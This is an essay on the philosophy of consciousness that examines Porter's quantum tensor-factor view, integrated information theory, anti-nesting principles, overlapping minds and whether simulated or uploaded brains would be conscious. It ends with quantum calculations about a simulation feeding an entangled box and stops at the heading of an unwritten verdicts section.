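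Mathematics contains many lower bounds of this kind. For example, if you draw four points on paper and join any of the pairs with lines, you can always arrange the drawing so that no lines cross. If you draw five points and join every pair, at least one crossing is unavoidable. Five points don't always force a crossing, since five points joined in a ring need none. The minimum of five follows from what a crossing is, not from anyone's choice.

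Porter's answer therefore has the right form, because a threshold need not be arbitrary if it follows from an exact structure. But "too tangled to draw neatly" has no exact minimum number of points, and Porter describes his structure only in psychological terms, as sensations, interpretations of them and thoughts about thoughts. Whether a very simple state counts as an interpretation of a sensation seems as open to borderline cases as whether a neuron is firing. Porter has given a reason to hope for a lower bound, but he can't supply one until he defines the structure exactly.

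### Adding one qubit at a time

Start with the entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and add a third qubit with a controlled-NOT gate, then a fourth, and so on. After each step the state is

(|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2,

and all the qubits form one factor. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a mind needs at least 1,000 distinguishable states to have room for its sensations and thoughts. Nine qubits have 512 and ten have 1,024, so the lower bound is exactly ten qubits. No factor contains nine and a half qubits, so no factor has a borderline size. To this extent, Porter does avoid the fuzziness he complains about in macrostates.

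The requirement of 1,000 states still needs a justification, since requiring 500 would put the bound at nine qubits and requiring 1,100 would put it at eleven. In this series, the tenth qubit reaches the bound and doubles the number of available states, but the actual state is still a superposition of "all 0" and "all 1", as it was for two qubits. If that pattern is too simple to be an experience in two qubits, it is presumably too simple in ten, or in 10²⁰.

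The number of qubits in the factor rises in whole steps, but the process that adds one can be gradual. Suppose the gate turns the tenth qubit only part of the way from |0⟩ to |1⟩, by an angle θ. If the nine qubits are in front, the state is

(|00…0⟩|0⟩ + |11…1⟩(cos θ|0⟩ + sin θ|1⟩))/√2.

When θ is zero, the tenth qubit has its own state and the large factor has nine qubits, too few for a mind. When θ is even slightly above zero, the large factor has ten qubits, which is enough. Yet with θ at a thousandth of a radian, the best possible measurement would correctly identify which of the two states the qubits were in only about 50.04 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

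Porter could reply that the structure of consciousness requires strong entanglement and so would be absent at such a small angle. But then consciousness would have to appear at some larger angle, and he would need to explain what is special about that angle. Or he could say that the world jumps between sets of factors and never passes through such states, but that depends on a rule for the jumps, which he hasn't given.

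### No threshold, a sliding scale, or a convention

Someone who finds every threshold arbitrary can avoid setting one by adopting panpsychism. In *Panpsychism*, Thomas Nagel says the view appears to follow from a few premises, each more plausible than its denial, though perhaps not more plausible than the denial of panpsychism. Georgiev's panexperientialism is a quantum version of the view.

Panpsychists need not believe that a stone has experience. Mørch's *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* defines panpsychism as the view that every physical thing is conscious, is made of conscious parts, or is part of a larger conscious whole. A stone could have conscious parts without being conscious itself, and a neuron could be part of a larger conscious whole. The definition doesn't settle which large things have experience as wholes, which was Porter's question about big factors.

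Another option is to treat consciousness as a continuous quantity, which doesn't require a line between small and big subsystems. Aaronson describes IIT as starting this way, since thermostats and photodiodes have small positive values of Φ and Tononi accepts that they are slightly conscious. But people also want to say that a system is conscious only if its value is *large*, and a continuous scale doesn't determine how large.

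One can then choose a cut-off by convention, as anaesthetists do. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, describe machines that convert a patient's brain waves into a score from 0, for no electrical activity, to 100, for full alertness. A score between 40 and 60 is supposed to mean that the patient is adequately anaesthetised. The manufacturers fitted the scale to data instead of deriving it from a theory, and about one patient in a thousand still has some experience of the operation. Such a convention can be useful as a guide to whether the patient feels anything, but it can't determine whether they do, because adjusting the scale wouldn't change what the patient feels.

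### The boundary problem

Any measure of consciousness, with or without a cut-off, has problems when researchers apply it to more than one system at a time. Fekete and colleagues distinguish three forms of this *boundary problem*. A measure that gives a high score to a brain will probably also give one to many parts of the brain, such as all of it except one neuron. It will also give a high score to the brain together with things that contribute nothing, such as a tooth filling. And it will classify a group of conscious people as conscious.

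*The Nesting Problem for Theories of Consciousness* (2020) describes a similar choice for anyone who proposes a sufficient condition for consciousness. If parts of an animal meet the condition, the visual cortex might have its own stream of experience, and so might the half billion neurons that line the gut. A theorist who rejects this has to refine the condition or defend the claim that no conscious thing can contain another.

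One way to choose among the candidates is to measure every subset of the brain's elements and look for the highest scores. One peak spanning both hemispheres of an ordinary brain would suggest one mind, and two peaks in a brain with severed hemispheres would suggest two. Fekete and colleagues call this method *hotspot analysis* and consider it ad hoc. Nobody can check the number of minds from outside, so there is little reason to trust the method in unfamiliar cases.

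They would prefer a property that belongs to a whole and couldn't belong to its parts independently. They call such a property *systemic*. To test for one, divide a system S into two parts, s and the remainder s̄, and work out how each would behave without the other. In the simplest case, where the property φ is a number, every such division must satisfy

φ(s) + φ(s̄) ≠ φ(S).

The system must also not be a part, in the same sense, of anything larger.

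As a crude example, let φ be the number of influences that run from one unit to another. If units A and B copy each other, the pair has φ = 2. Each unit alone has φ = 0, so the pair passes because its φ differs from the sum of its parts' φ. Adding a third unit, C, that affects nothing and that nothing affects, leaves φ at 2, which equals the pair's 2 plus C's 0. The system therefore includes only A and B.

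In principle, this deals with all three forms of the boundary problem. A brain's parts would not count as wholes, the tooth filling would add nothing, and people who were already wholes could not be parts of a group mind. Fekete and colleagues apply the idea to a swarm of bees. If a bee's brain would respond the same way to holograms of dancing bees as to real ones, the other bees are only inputs, and there is no hive mind. If the presence of the swarm changes the rules by which each brain works, there might be a hive mind. Fekete and colleagues think people in the United States are only inputs to one another, like the bees in the first case, although wiring brains together densely enough might fuse them.

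A weakness of the test is that any influence, however faint, can make a unit part of the whole. If C has a single faint influence on A in the same three-unit example, the total rises to 3, while the pair and C still score 2 and 0 separately. Those scores don't add up to 3, so the whole now includes C. A more refined property would give a faint connection a tiny value instead of a full point, but the total would still differ slightly from the sum of the separate scores, and the test depends only on whether they differ. Ignoring differences below some minimum would bring back a cut-off by convention.

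The test is also hard to carry out on a brain. Switching off the brain stem would end a person's experience, but that wouldn't show whether the brain stem is part of what has the experience or only keeps the rest alive. Fekete and colleagues admit that they can't yet give an example of a system that provably has the kind of property they need, and that they don't know whether single cells or even molecules might qualify.

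They also argue that the property should depend on how a system behaves across all its possible states. IIT identifies conscious systems by their current state, so for all anyone knows, someone who watches a film and then discusses it might have one complex at the back of her brain while watching and a different one at the front while talking. It would then be unclear why both experiences belonged to the same person.

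### Putnam's clause

A theorist can also ban conscious parts outright, as Hilary Putnam did in an early statement of functionalism, *The nature of mental states* (1975). He proposes that an organism can feel pain if it has the right functional organisation, meaning the right probabilities of moving from each state and sensory input to the next state and action. He adds that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that separately have such an organisation. This condition is meant to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing that feels pain.

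Schwitzgebel's *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* calls rules like this *anti-nesting principles*. Unrestricted ones never allow a conscious thing to have conscious parts, while restricted ones forbid it only under certain conditions. IIT's exclusion rule, like Putnam's, is unrestricted. *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015) describes Putnam's version as almost unmotivated, and Putnam indeed gives no reason why a swarm could not feel pain. Daily Ant's *Philosophy Phriday Anty Nesting and Anty Combination* (2019) suggests that Putnam meant to exclude only cases where the parts' consciousness plays a crucial role in making the whole conscious. This narrower rule is more plausible but still lacks a justification.

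Putnam's clause can also wrongly exclude people. Suppose that each hemisphere of a woman's brain has an organisation of the kind that makes pain possible. Taken literally, the clause implies that the woman as a whole cannot feel pain. Putnam wanted to rule out swarms of bees while still counting the individual bees, but his clause rules out any whole whose parts have the right organisation, even a person who we were sure could feel pain.

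### Does a brain contain many minds?

In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules examine an argument that brains have conscious parts. The first premise is that some groups of neurons in a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation. The second is that being part of a larger conscious system does not stop them from being conscious. If both premises are true, some groups of neurons in a brain are conscious, although the person can't report their experiences.

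Comparisons with animals give the first premise some appeal. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million, so a human brain has enough neurons for nearly 400 chickens. Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, and a human brain has enough for 8.6 million groups of that size. If we give each premise a probability of only 5 per cent, and another 5 per cent to the claim that all the neurons divide into conscious groups of 10,000, the expected number of minds in one human brain is still about 1,076.

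Some theories of consciousness also seem to support the premise. Global workspace theories tie consciousness to broadcasting information across the brain. But a group of neurons can broadcast information among all its members without reaching the rest of the brain, and it isn't obvious why only the wider broadcast should produce experience.

Fischer and colleagues doubt the first premise for two reasons. One is that most scientific theories of consciousness try to find what accompanies people's reports of experience. If broadcasting reliably accompanies such reports in whole human brains, it doesn't follow that anything that broadcasts is conscious. Someone who treats the theory as a full account of what consciousness is can draw that conclusion, but the evidence for this stronger claim is much weaker.

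Their other reason is that a subsystem can have as many neurons as a fly without being organised like one. A fruit fly's 200,000 neurons evolved to keep it alive, while the same number in a human visual system evolved to do a small part of a person's seeing. Extra neurons may make perception more precise without repeating all the functions that consciousness requires. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is very unlikely.

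This is a good reply to the claim that a person's head contains millions of insect-like minds, but it is much weaker against the claim that large subsystems are conscious. A woman's brain would almost certainly remain conscious if she lost one neuron. Everything but that neuron is already a part of her brain, with nearly the same organisation as the whole. There are about 86 billion such parts, one for each neuron left out. It seems absurd to count 86 billion people, but anyone who excludes these parts has to explain why each is unconscious now and would become conscious if the neuron it leaves out died.

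### A part's experience and its surroundings

*Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (Mørch 2019) argues that almost every theory of consciousness faces this difficulty. It sets out three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true. The first is that consciousness is *intrinsic*, meaning that it depends on a system's surroundings only through their effects on the system itself. The second is that conscious systems don't overlap. The third is that consciousness consists in more fundamental properties, such as those of neurons. If the first and third claims are true, the brain without one neuron has all it needs to be conscious, so it and the whole brain are overlapping conscious systems.

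A ban on overlap therefore means that a system can stop being conscious because of a change outside it, somewhat as the tallest person in a room stops being the tallest when someone taller walks in. Mørch imagines connecting brains in a grid whose integrated information rises with each brain. At some point, perhaps when the trillionth brain joins, the grid becomes more integrated than any brain in it. Under IIT's exclusion rule, all the brains then lose their experience at once, including distant ones that the new connection has not affected. Tononi told her that noise in the connections might stop the grid's integrated information from rising that far. She answers that a noiseless grid still seems possible in principle, and that a real grid could become more integrated than its members if they were conscious elements simpler than brains.

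Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, makes the same point about an electorate, in which one more vote could make everyone's consciousness vanish. He thinks this violates a principle materialists should want to keep: beings with similar behaviour, reports, functions and evolutionary history should not differ radically in whether they are conscious.

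Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, sharpens the objection with a pair of duplicates. He imagines a part of someone's brain that IIT counts as unconscious because it belongs to a more integrated whole. He then imagines an exact copy of that part, with the rest of the brain replaced by a simple device that sends the copy the same signals at the same times. The copy goes through exactly the same states as the original but no longer belongs to a more integrated whole, so IIT can count the copy as conscious and the original as its zombie duplicate. IIT would also imply that anyone who knew the theory was true, and knew she was conscious, could infer that she was not part of a more integrated system anywhere in the universe.

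Blackmon concludes that we should accept overlapping minds. This may be less extravagant than it sounds if the minds can share experiences. The philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that experiences belonging to different subjects could be unified, though probably only where the subjects overlap. A headache might then be a single pain shared by a whole brain and the same brain minus any one neuron, rather than 86 billion separate pains.

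Mørch prefers to keep consciousness intrinsic and free of overlap, and to deny that it consists in anything more fundamental. Blackmon replies that this does not help IIT, because his two duplicates still differ. But it does help Porter, who already treats each tensor factor as a fundamental thing. Given a fixed division into particles, two wholes that have pure states and do not factor cannot partly overlap, because the particles they shared would also have a pure state, and each whole would then factor. A part of an entangled whole also always has a different reduced state from an isolated system with a pure state, so the part and the isolated system can't be duplicates. Slight entanglement with its surroundings could still stop a part of a brain from being a separate mind, but it would also change the part itself.

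## Whether a simulation of a conscious system is conscious

On Porter's view, the many small tensor factors in an ordinary computer could simulate the one big factor that is a person's mind without being conscious themselves. Reproducing how a conscious system changes is different from having the property that makes it conscious.

A laptop can simulate the entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, for example, by storing its four amplitudes (roughly 0.707, 0, 0 and 0.707) in four places in memory. To simulate a gate, the laptop multiplies and adds these numbers. To simulate a measurement, it picks 00 or 11 at random with even odds. Its predictions about the pair are all correct, but storing the amplitudes does not entangle the four places in memory.

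Porter adds that a small factor might become conscious if it somehow grew into a big one, but that a collection of small factors never would.

### Would consciousness do any work?

One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked whether this makes consciousness an *epiphenomenon*, a by-product with no effects. If an unconscious computer can do everything a human brain does, experience seems to contribute nothing.

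Porter replied that consciousness would have no effects only if it were a subjective property added to a thing's physical properties. He held that experiences *are* the physical properties of a big factor, so they are causes like any other physical properties.

This is a good reply. An electric motor can replace a car's petrol engine, but that doesn't show the petrol did nothing. Similarly, small factors might produce a scream by some other route, even though pain produces it in a human being. But the reply depends on his still unexplained claim that an experience and a quantum state are the same thing.

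### Why trust the conviction of being conscious?

Porter's argument begins from his certainty that his own experience is real. Another reader asked why Porter believes he is conscious if a classical copy of him would express the same certainty and be wrong.

Porter compared this to asking why you think you exist, given that books contain fictional characters. He admitted he didn't know exactly what happens when he confirms by inspection that he is conscious. But he saw no reason to distrust the process just because unconscious machines could mimic its causal structure.

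A simulated woman differs from a fictional character such as Sherlock Holmes in a way that weakens the comparison between them. Conan Doyle wrote Holmes's words, and no reasoning takes place in Holmes. When a simulated woman says "I am conscious", a real process produces the words, and it matches step by step the process that leads a real woman to say them. If that process would produce the same words with or without experience, the words are not evidence of experience.

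Porter could answer that the two women have different evidence. The real woman's belief rests on the pain itself, which the copy lacks. Someone who sees an apple can likewise know that it is there, even though someone else might hallucinate one and be just as sure. This answer defends the belief of anyone who is conscious, but no one can use it to find out whether she is conscious, since the copy would give the same answer.

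His position is at least stronger than that of someone who believes in zombies physically identical to people. His imitations differ physically from people, so a physical fact could make one woman's belief true and the other's false. But that fact makes no difference to what either woman says.

Integrated information theory (IIT) faces the same objection. Campero and colleagues note that a feedforward system, whose Φ is zero, can reproduce any input-output function. Anyone who accepts IIT must therefore allow that an unconscious system could behave exactly as a person does, including insisting that it is conscious. Computational functionalists who deny that a lookup table is conscious have a similar problem, though they can at least believe a copy that says it is conscious if it shares a person's organisation.

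### What "equivalent" leaves out

The reader who worried about epiphenomena reasoned that every quantum algorithm has an equivalent classical one. This is true if "equivalent" means giving the same answers with the same probabilities, but equivalent algorithms can need vastly different amounts of computing resources.

A general state of 50 qubits has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, amplitudes. At 16 bytes each, storing them takes about 18 million gigabytes. For 300 qubits, there are more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe. Some methods use far less memory, but in the general case they take exponentially longer.

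Entanglement is necessary to make a quantum system hard to simulate, because product states take so few amplitudes to describe, but it isn't sufficient. The *Gottesman–Knill theorem* covers circuits in which every qubit starts in |0⟩ and the only gates are Hadamard, controlled-NOT and a gate that multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by the imaginary number *i*. These circuits can entangle one half of the 50 qubits with the other half as strongly as quantum mechanics allows, and can make all 10¹⁵ amplitudes non-zero. A laptop can still simulate them easily, including measurements of whether each qubit is 0 or 1.

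A classical computer can simulate such a circuit by storing a list of facts about the state instead of its amplitudes. The entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 is the only two-qubit state with parity 0 and phase 0, so those two facts identify it. A 50-qubit state from such a circuit needs 50 similar facts of 101 bits each, or 5,050 bits in total. Each gate changes the facts by a simple rule. This method fails once the circuit contains many gates of other kinds.

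The size of a tensor factor therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to imitate. Porter's own suggestion about experience might even make imitation easy. If the self moves from one basis state to another and is never in a superposition of them, a computer needs only *n* bits to record which of the 2ⁿ basis states an *n*-qubit self is in, though it still has to calculate the next one.

This matters for the objection about epiphenomena, because one can ask why natural selection would have produced a big factor when small ones could do the same job. Porter could answer that small factors would need an enormous amount of computation to do it, but would need a different answer if they could imitate the big factor with little computation. The amount of computation doesn't affect whether the imitation is conscious, however, because a long calculation doesn't entangle the numbers in a computer's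 memory.

Separate classical parts also can't match an entangled pair in every situation. If two distant experimenters each choose between different measurements, an entangled pair can give correlated results that, by Bell's theorem, no two classical devices can reproduce without exchanging signals. A simulation inside one computer avoids this limit because its parts can exchange signals before it displays any results. This need for signals is probably why Porter's small factors have to interact.

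### Simulated storms and simulated stomachs

Searle's objection to simulated minds doesn't rely on quantum mechanics. In 1980 he pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Likewise, a computer that simulates the chemistry of a stomach doesn't digest anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes his related view that consciousness is a biological feature of the brain, much as digestion is a function of the stomach.

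But some simulations do the thing they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and a program that simulates a chess player can beat you at chess. Searle and his opponents disagree about whether experience is more like rain or more like addition, so the storm example illustrates his view but doesn't support it. To support it, he would have to identify something that experience requires and that brains have but simulations lack.

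### A computer that simulates four units

Supporters of IIT think they can identify what a simulation lacks. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing". *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls this a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, because on this view neither the program's behaviour nor its high-level design makes any difference to consciousness.

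One argument for the view concerns visual space. A camera can follow a moving dot as well as a person can, but *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that nothing inside the camera has to have the rich structure of the space the person sees. This shows that doing a task isn't enough for consciousness, which most computational functionalists already accept. The argument has little bearing on a brain simulation, which reproduces the person's internal processes as well as her eye movements.

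Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) address the harder case in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* by comparing simple systems with a computer that simulates them. One of the simulated systems, PQRS, has four on/off units that influence one another through feedback. The computer is a 117-unit *stored-program* machine, which keeps its instructions in memory. Chandaria and colleagues report that it always gives the same output as PQRS for the same input, but that its connections run mostly in one direction.

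The four units have a Φ of 391.25 *ibits*, the unit in which IIT measures information. The computer has 29 times as many units but a Φ of less than 6 ibits. The same circuits can simulate a different system with a different program, and Findlay and colleagues conclude that the mismatch in Φ doesn't depend on what the simulated system does. They add that a computer might be able to simulate the neurons in a person's brain without having the person's experience, though this extrapolates from very small systems.

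The example also does not count against computational functionalists who think experience depends on the algorithm. Chandaria and colleagues point out that PQRS and the computer use different algorithms, so they are equivalent in behaviour but not in computation. These functionalists can therefore agree that the two differ in experience.

However, whether the algorithms differ depends on how closely one looks. Suppose the computer keeps the values of P, Q, R and S in four separate memory cells. Someone who looked at these cells only once per simulated step would see them depend on one another just as the four units do, and would not see the machinery that works between those moments. Functionalists need to decide whether they can legitimately ignore this machinery, because if they can, the computer has the same organisation as PQRS.

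Under the 2025 revision of IIT, deterministic systems such as PQRS and an error-free computer are not conscious at all, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with noisy units. The same is true of the three deterministic counting circuits in IIT 4.0. Albantakis and colleagues found that two of those circuits had the same φₛ of 2 but very different structures, with a Φ of only 3.64 in one of them. Under IIT 4.0, a functional copy could therefore be as integrated as the original and still have much less experience.

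Under IIT, two systems with the same cause-effect structure have the same experience, whatever they are made of, so silicon hardware does not prevent a system from being conscious. Tononi and Koch accept that an electronic device would be conscious if its physical connections and dynamics resembled those of a brain.

The calculation shows what IIT implies, so it is not evidence for IIT. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that more sophisticated machines won't settle the dispute between IIT and computational functionalism either, and that the better theory will be the one that explains more about human consciousness.

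### Georgiev's argument against uploading

Georgiev identifies a mind with the complete quantum state of a brain, and infers that nobody could upload a mind to a silicon chip. His example is an ion channel, a protein that opens to let potassium through a neuron's membrane. Its voltage sensor consists of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen atoms. The sensor's quantum state has non-zero amplitudes for finding these atoms in various arrangements and zero amplitude for finding silicon. If a chip took on this state, no measurement could find silicon in it, because it would have become an ion channel. Georgiev argues that, for the same reason, a chip that took on the complete state of a brain would turn into brain tissue.

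This is right about complete quantum states, but uploading a mind means making the chip's states correspond to the brain's states, not making them identical. Even quantum information can move between materials in this way. Physicists can transfer a qubit's amplitudes *a* and *b* from an atom to a photon without turning the photon into an atom. They let two polarisations of the light stand for two energy levels of the atom.

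Georgiev can insist that a mind is the whole quantum state, not just some of its amplitudes, but then every physical detail matters. Replacing one hydrogen atom in a woman's brain with heavy hydrogen would also change the brain's quantum state, and her brain constantly exchanges atoms with her blood. If her experience stays much the same through such changes, some differences in quantum state matter less than others. Georgiev would then need a further argument that the difference between carbon and silicon is one that matters.

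The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Georgiev thinks every pure state is an experience, so the chip would have experiences of some kind, just not the uploaded person's. His rule for counting minds gives him a better argument against classical simulations. If the parts of a computer have separate pure states, they are many elementary minds, and none of them is the simulated person.

Georgiev has a separate reason to deny that a simulated person has free will. Simulations usually get their chance events from a *pseudorandom number generator*, a deterministic program whose results only look random. Someone could instead connect the simulation to a quantum device whose results are undetermined, but Georgiev would presumably say that the choices belonged to the device. He compares such cases to chess pieces, which move unpredictably only because the players choose where to put them.

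### Describing an organisation and having it

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that calling something a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious. They begin by distinguishing the different relations that the word "simulation" is used for.

A climate model simulates a storm because people interpret its numbers as pressures and wind speeds. To *implement* a computation, a machine must also have the right transitions between states, including ones it never happens to make, as Chalmers requires. The machine *realises* the computation if the states involved are also real divisions of the machine itself, so that changing one of them changes what the machine does next. A *duplicate* also has the same physical make-up as the original. Kanai and Ma think that consciousness, if it is computational, requires realisation but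 not duplication, and that an observer's interpretation is not enough.

They illustrate realisation with two on/off components, x and y, and an input that is 0 or 1. At each step, x takes y's previous value, and y takes x's previous value, flipped if the input is 1. Only x is visible from outside. If both start at 0 and the input is 1 at the first step and 0 after that, x goes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and keeps alternating.

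One machine computes the successive values of x and y using two memory registers that it keeps overwriting. Another has no feedback and uses a fresh pair of components for each step, up to some limit. A third is a lookup table. Within that limit, all three produce the same outputs, but they differ in what an experimenter would have to do to hold y at 0 from the first update onwards. In the machine with registers, she has to hold only one component, and x then stays at 0. In the machine without feedback, she would have to hold a different component for each step. The lookup table has no component corresponding to y, unless its physical organisation happens to include one.

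Kanai and Ma therefore agree with supporters of IIT that systems with the same behaviour can differ in ways that matter for consciousness. They also prove a theorem: if consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic organisation, and a simulation has the same intrinsic organisation as a brain, then the simulation has the same kind of consciousness. They admit that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The theorem is meant to make anyone who denies that a brain simulation is conscious say what the simulation lacks. Porter can answer that a laptop contains no large tensor factor, but Searle's rainstorm analogy doesn't by itself identify anything the simulation lacks.

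Since no chip would match a brain exactly, they also assume that small differences in organisation make only small differences to experience. A supporter of Porter's view or IIT could reject this assumption, because both allow a tiny physical change to move or remove the boundary of a mind.

Their answer to Maudlin's puzzle about idle parts is also incomplete. They count a component only if it is active in producing the system's present state, so jamming an idle circuit would remove no experience. But a silent neuron can influence its neighbours by staying silent, as Campero and colleagues suggest, so it isn't obvious which silent parts are idle and which help produce the system's state.

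The least settled part of Kanai and Ma's account is the choice of *grain*, or level of detail. A computer that simulates a brain has one organisation at the level of its transistors and another at the level of the simulated neurons. Kanai and Ma object that IIT-based arguments treat the hardware components as the units, which they consider an outsider's way of dividing up the machine. The objection is only partly fair, because IIT itself requires a search over different ways of grouping components. They also suggest units that combine several hardware variables, such as weighted sums of voltages, which might better capture the system's own organisation.

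Unlike IIT, Kanai and Ma leave open the possibility that several grains are conscious at once, in which case a simulated brain could have experience at the level of its neurons regardless of what the transistors are doing. They don't claim that IIT's exclusion rule is false, but they offer no other rule for choosing a grain. If a brain and a computer had the same organisation at one grain but not at another, their account wouldn't determine which grain decides whether the computer is conscious.

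## What the criteria say about a classical simulation fed into an entangled system

In the quantum box case, a classical computer simulates a brain and sends its states into a box of entangled particles, which sends nothing back. Neither Porter nor the commenter who devised the case worked out what would happen inside the box. The calculations below are original but use only textbook quantum mechanics. Most of the verdicts are also inferences, because only Porter has discussed this device.

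### How the simulation and the box are connected

In the simplest arrangement, the computer holds a bit *b* and uses it to choose what to do to the box. It might send in a laser pulse if the bit is 1 and do nothing if it is 0. If the box starts in the state |Φ⟩, and U₀ and U₁ are the two operations, then

|0⟩|Φ⟩ → |0⟩U₀|Φ⟩ and |1⟩|Φ⟩ → |1⟩U₁|Φ⟩.

Both results are products. The bit controls what happens to the box without becoming entangled with it, and this remains true however many bits the computer sends. The computer's own parts also become no more entangled with one another than they were before. (A real pulse would become very slightly entangled with the particles it hit, so a strict rule about entanglement would need some way to ignore that.)

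Now suppose the bit is in a superposition. The result is

(|0⟩U₀|Φ⟩ + |1⟩U₁|Φ⟩)/√2,

which is entangled unless the two operations have the same effect on the box. But the simulation is then no longer classical. A bit in an ordinary computer involves huge numbers of electrons and decoheres almost at once, so keeping it in a superposition would take a quantum computer. Everything in the simulation that depended on the bit would have to be in a superposition as well. If the bit recorded whether a simulated woman had answered "yes" or "no", she would be in a superposition of having given each answer.

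Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) discusses an agent in this situation, who thinks about her favourite colour in one branch and her favourite ice cream in the other. To confirm the superposition, an experimenter would probably have to run her thoughts forwards and backwards many times. Aaronson thinks it is at least plausible that she would experience nothing.

A classical computer could also get its bit from a quantum coin toss. If quantum states never collapse, the computer and the box would be entangled across branches, but within each branch they would still be in a product state.

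### A bit that no part of the box contains

Let the box hold *n* qubits in the state (|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2. If the bit is 0, the computer does nothing. If it is 1, the computer applies a gate to one of the qubits that leaves |0⟩ alone and multiplies |1⟩ by −1. The box is then in

(|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2 for *b* = 0, or

(|00…0⟩ − |11…1⟩)/√2 for *b* = 1.

It makes no difference which qubit the gate acts on.

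The bit is stored in the whole box and in no smaller part of it. If any one particle is missing, measuring the rest gives all 0s or all 1s with equal probability, and they can't show interference because the missing particle distinguishes the two terms. Their reduced state is the same for both signs, so someone who has only these particles can only guess the bit. With all the particles, they can read the bit by applying a Hadamard gate to each, measuring them, and counting the 1s, which are even in number for a plus and odd for a minus.

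The smallest case is a pair of qubits in a Bell state, which *Undetermined states* (2008) gives as a trivial example before constructing larger ones for cryptography. Walck and Lyons (2008), in *The Parts Determine the Whole except for n-Qubit Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States*, proved that this behaviour is very unusual. If the reduced states of its parts don't fix a pure state, it must have the form *a*|00…0⟩ + *b*|11…1⟩, with both amplitudes nonzero, or be convertible to that form by single-qubit operations. They conclude that only these states contain information at the level of all *n* particles. The sign-flip example is therefore about the best example for the view that an entangled whole contains something its parts lack.

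Even so, the whole contains very little of the simulation. A second 1 flips the sign back, so the sign records only whether the computer has sent an even or odd number of 1s. The sequences 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1 both leave a minus. If a simulated brain sends a billion bits, half of all the possible histories leave the box in exactly the same state. An entangled system of 10²⁰ particles holds no more of the simulation than one of 10².

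### How much anyone could read out

*Holevo's bound* is a theorem that limits how much a measurement of a quantum system can reveal about what someone put into it. If input *x* has probability pₓ and leaves the system in state ρₓ, the information available is at most

χ = S(ρ) − Σ pₓ S(ρₓ),

where ρ is the average of the states and S is entropy in bits. If both signs are equally likely, the average state of the box has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate state is pure and has an entropy of zero, so χ = 1. For any group of *n* − 1 particles, the average state and the separate states are all the same and have an entropy of 1 bit, so χ = 1 − 1 = 0.

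Other ways of feeding the box could store more, up to *n* bits in *n* qubits. Suppose the computer can also flip particles between 0 and 1. A box of three particles then has eight distinguishable states:

(|000⟩ ± |111⟩)/√2, (|001⟩ ± |110⟩)/√2, (|010⟩ ± |101⟩)/√2, (|011⟩ ± |100⟩)/√2.

That is enough for three bits, and all three particles remain entangled. But two of the bits only record which particles agree, which can be found by looking at pairs. In a box of 100 particles that works this way, 99 of the 100 bits are available from pairs, and only one is held by the whole.

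Recording which neurons in a human brain are firing at a given moment takes about 86 billion bits, one for each neuron. The smaller of the commenter's two boxes, with 100 qubits, can't store even one such snapshot, despite its 10³⁰ amplitudes. The larger, with 10²⁰ qubits, could store more than a billion, or about 13 days of brain activity at a thousand snapshots per second. But a large enough stack of hard disks could store them too, and nobody in the discussion thought that a recording of a brain would be conscious.

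The claim that the whole holds the sign also assumes that the particles are the right parts. In the sign-flip example, we could instead keep the first qubit and describe each of the others by whether it agrees with the first. The state of the box is then a product of *n* factors, one of which holds the sign by itself.

### Throwing the outputs away

Since the box returns nothing, the simulated woman will say the same things with or without it.

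In a comment on Aaronson's talk, Porter defended the view that experience has effects even if an unconscious simulation can imitate them. Smoke machines could imitate the smoke of a burning building well enough to bring the fire brigade, but that wouldn't show that real smoke has nothing to do with fire. This is a fair defence of his theory of the brain, in which the entangled self is supposed to help cause what a person says. It doesn't apply to the box, which causes none of the simulated woman's remarks, so any experience in the box would have no effect on what she says.

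A simulation on a quantum computer is different because the box can affect it without returning anything. For example, a Hadamard gate normally turns a bit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into |0⟩. But if the bit first controls the sign of the box, measuring the bit after the gate gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, because the box is now in distinguishable states in the two branches. Discarding the box then decoheres the simulation.

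Discarding the outputs also leaves open what happens to the box afterwards. It might stay perfectly isolated, or a stray particle might pass through and flip from 0 to 1 if one of the box's particles is 1. In that case the state becomes

(|00…0⟩|0⟩ ± |11…1⟩|1⟩)/√2,

where the last qubit is the stray particle. The box alone is now an even mixture of all 0s and all 1s, whatever the sign was, so the bit belongs to the box and the stray particle together. No test of a smaller group of the box's particles would reveal the change. *Maximum entropy methods for quantum state compatibility problems* (2022) gives the three-particle version, in which the entangled state and an even mixture of 000 and 111 have the same reduced states for every pair.

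Disturbing any one particle is enough to stop a box from being a separate entangled system, so boxes with more particles tend to last less time. Suppose each particle would go undisturbed for 30,000 years on average, independently of the others. A box of 100 particles would then last about 300 years, and a box of 10²⁰ about a hundred-millionth of a second. The larger box seems a better candidate for a mind on Porter's view, but it is far less likely to remain a separate entangled system.

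### The verdicts

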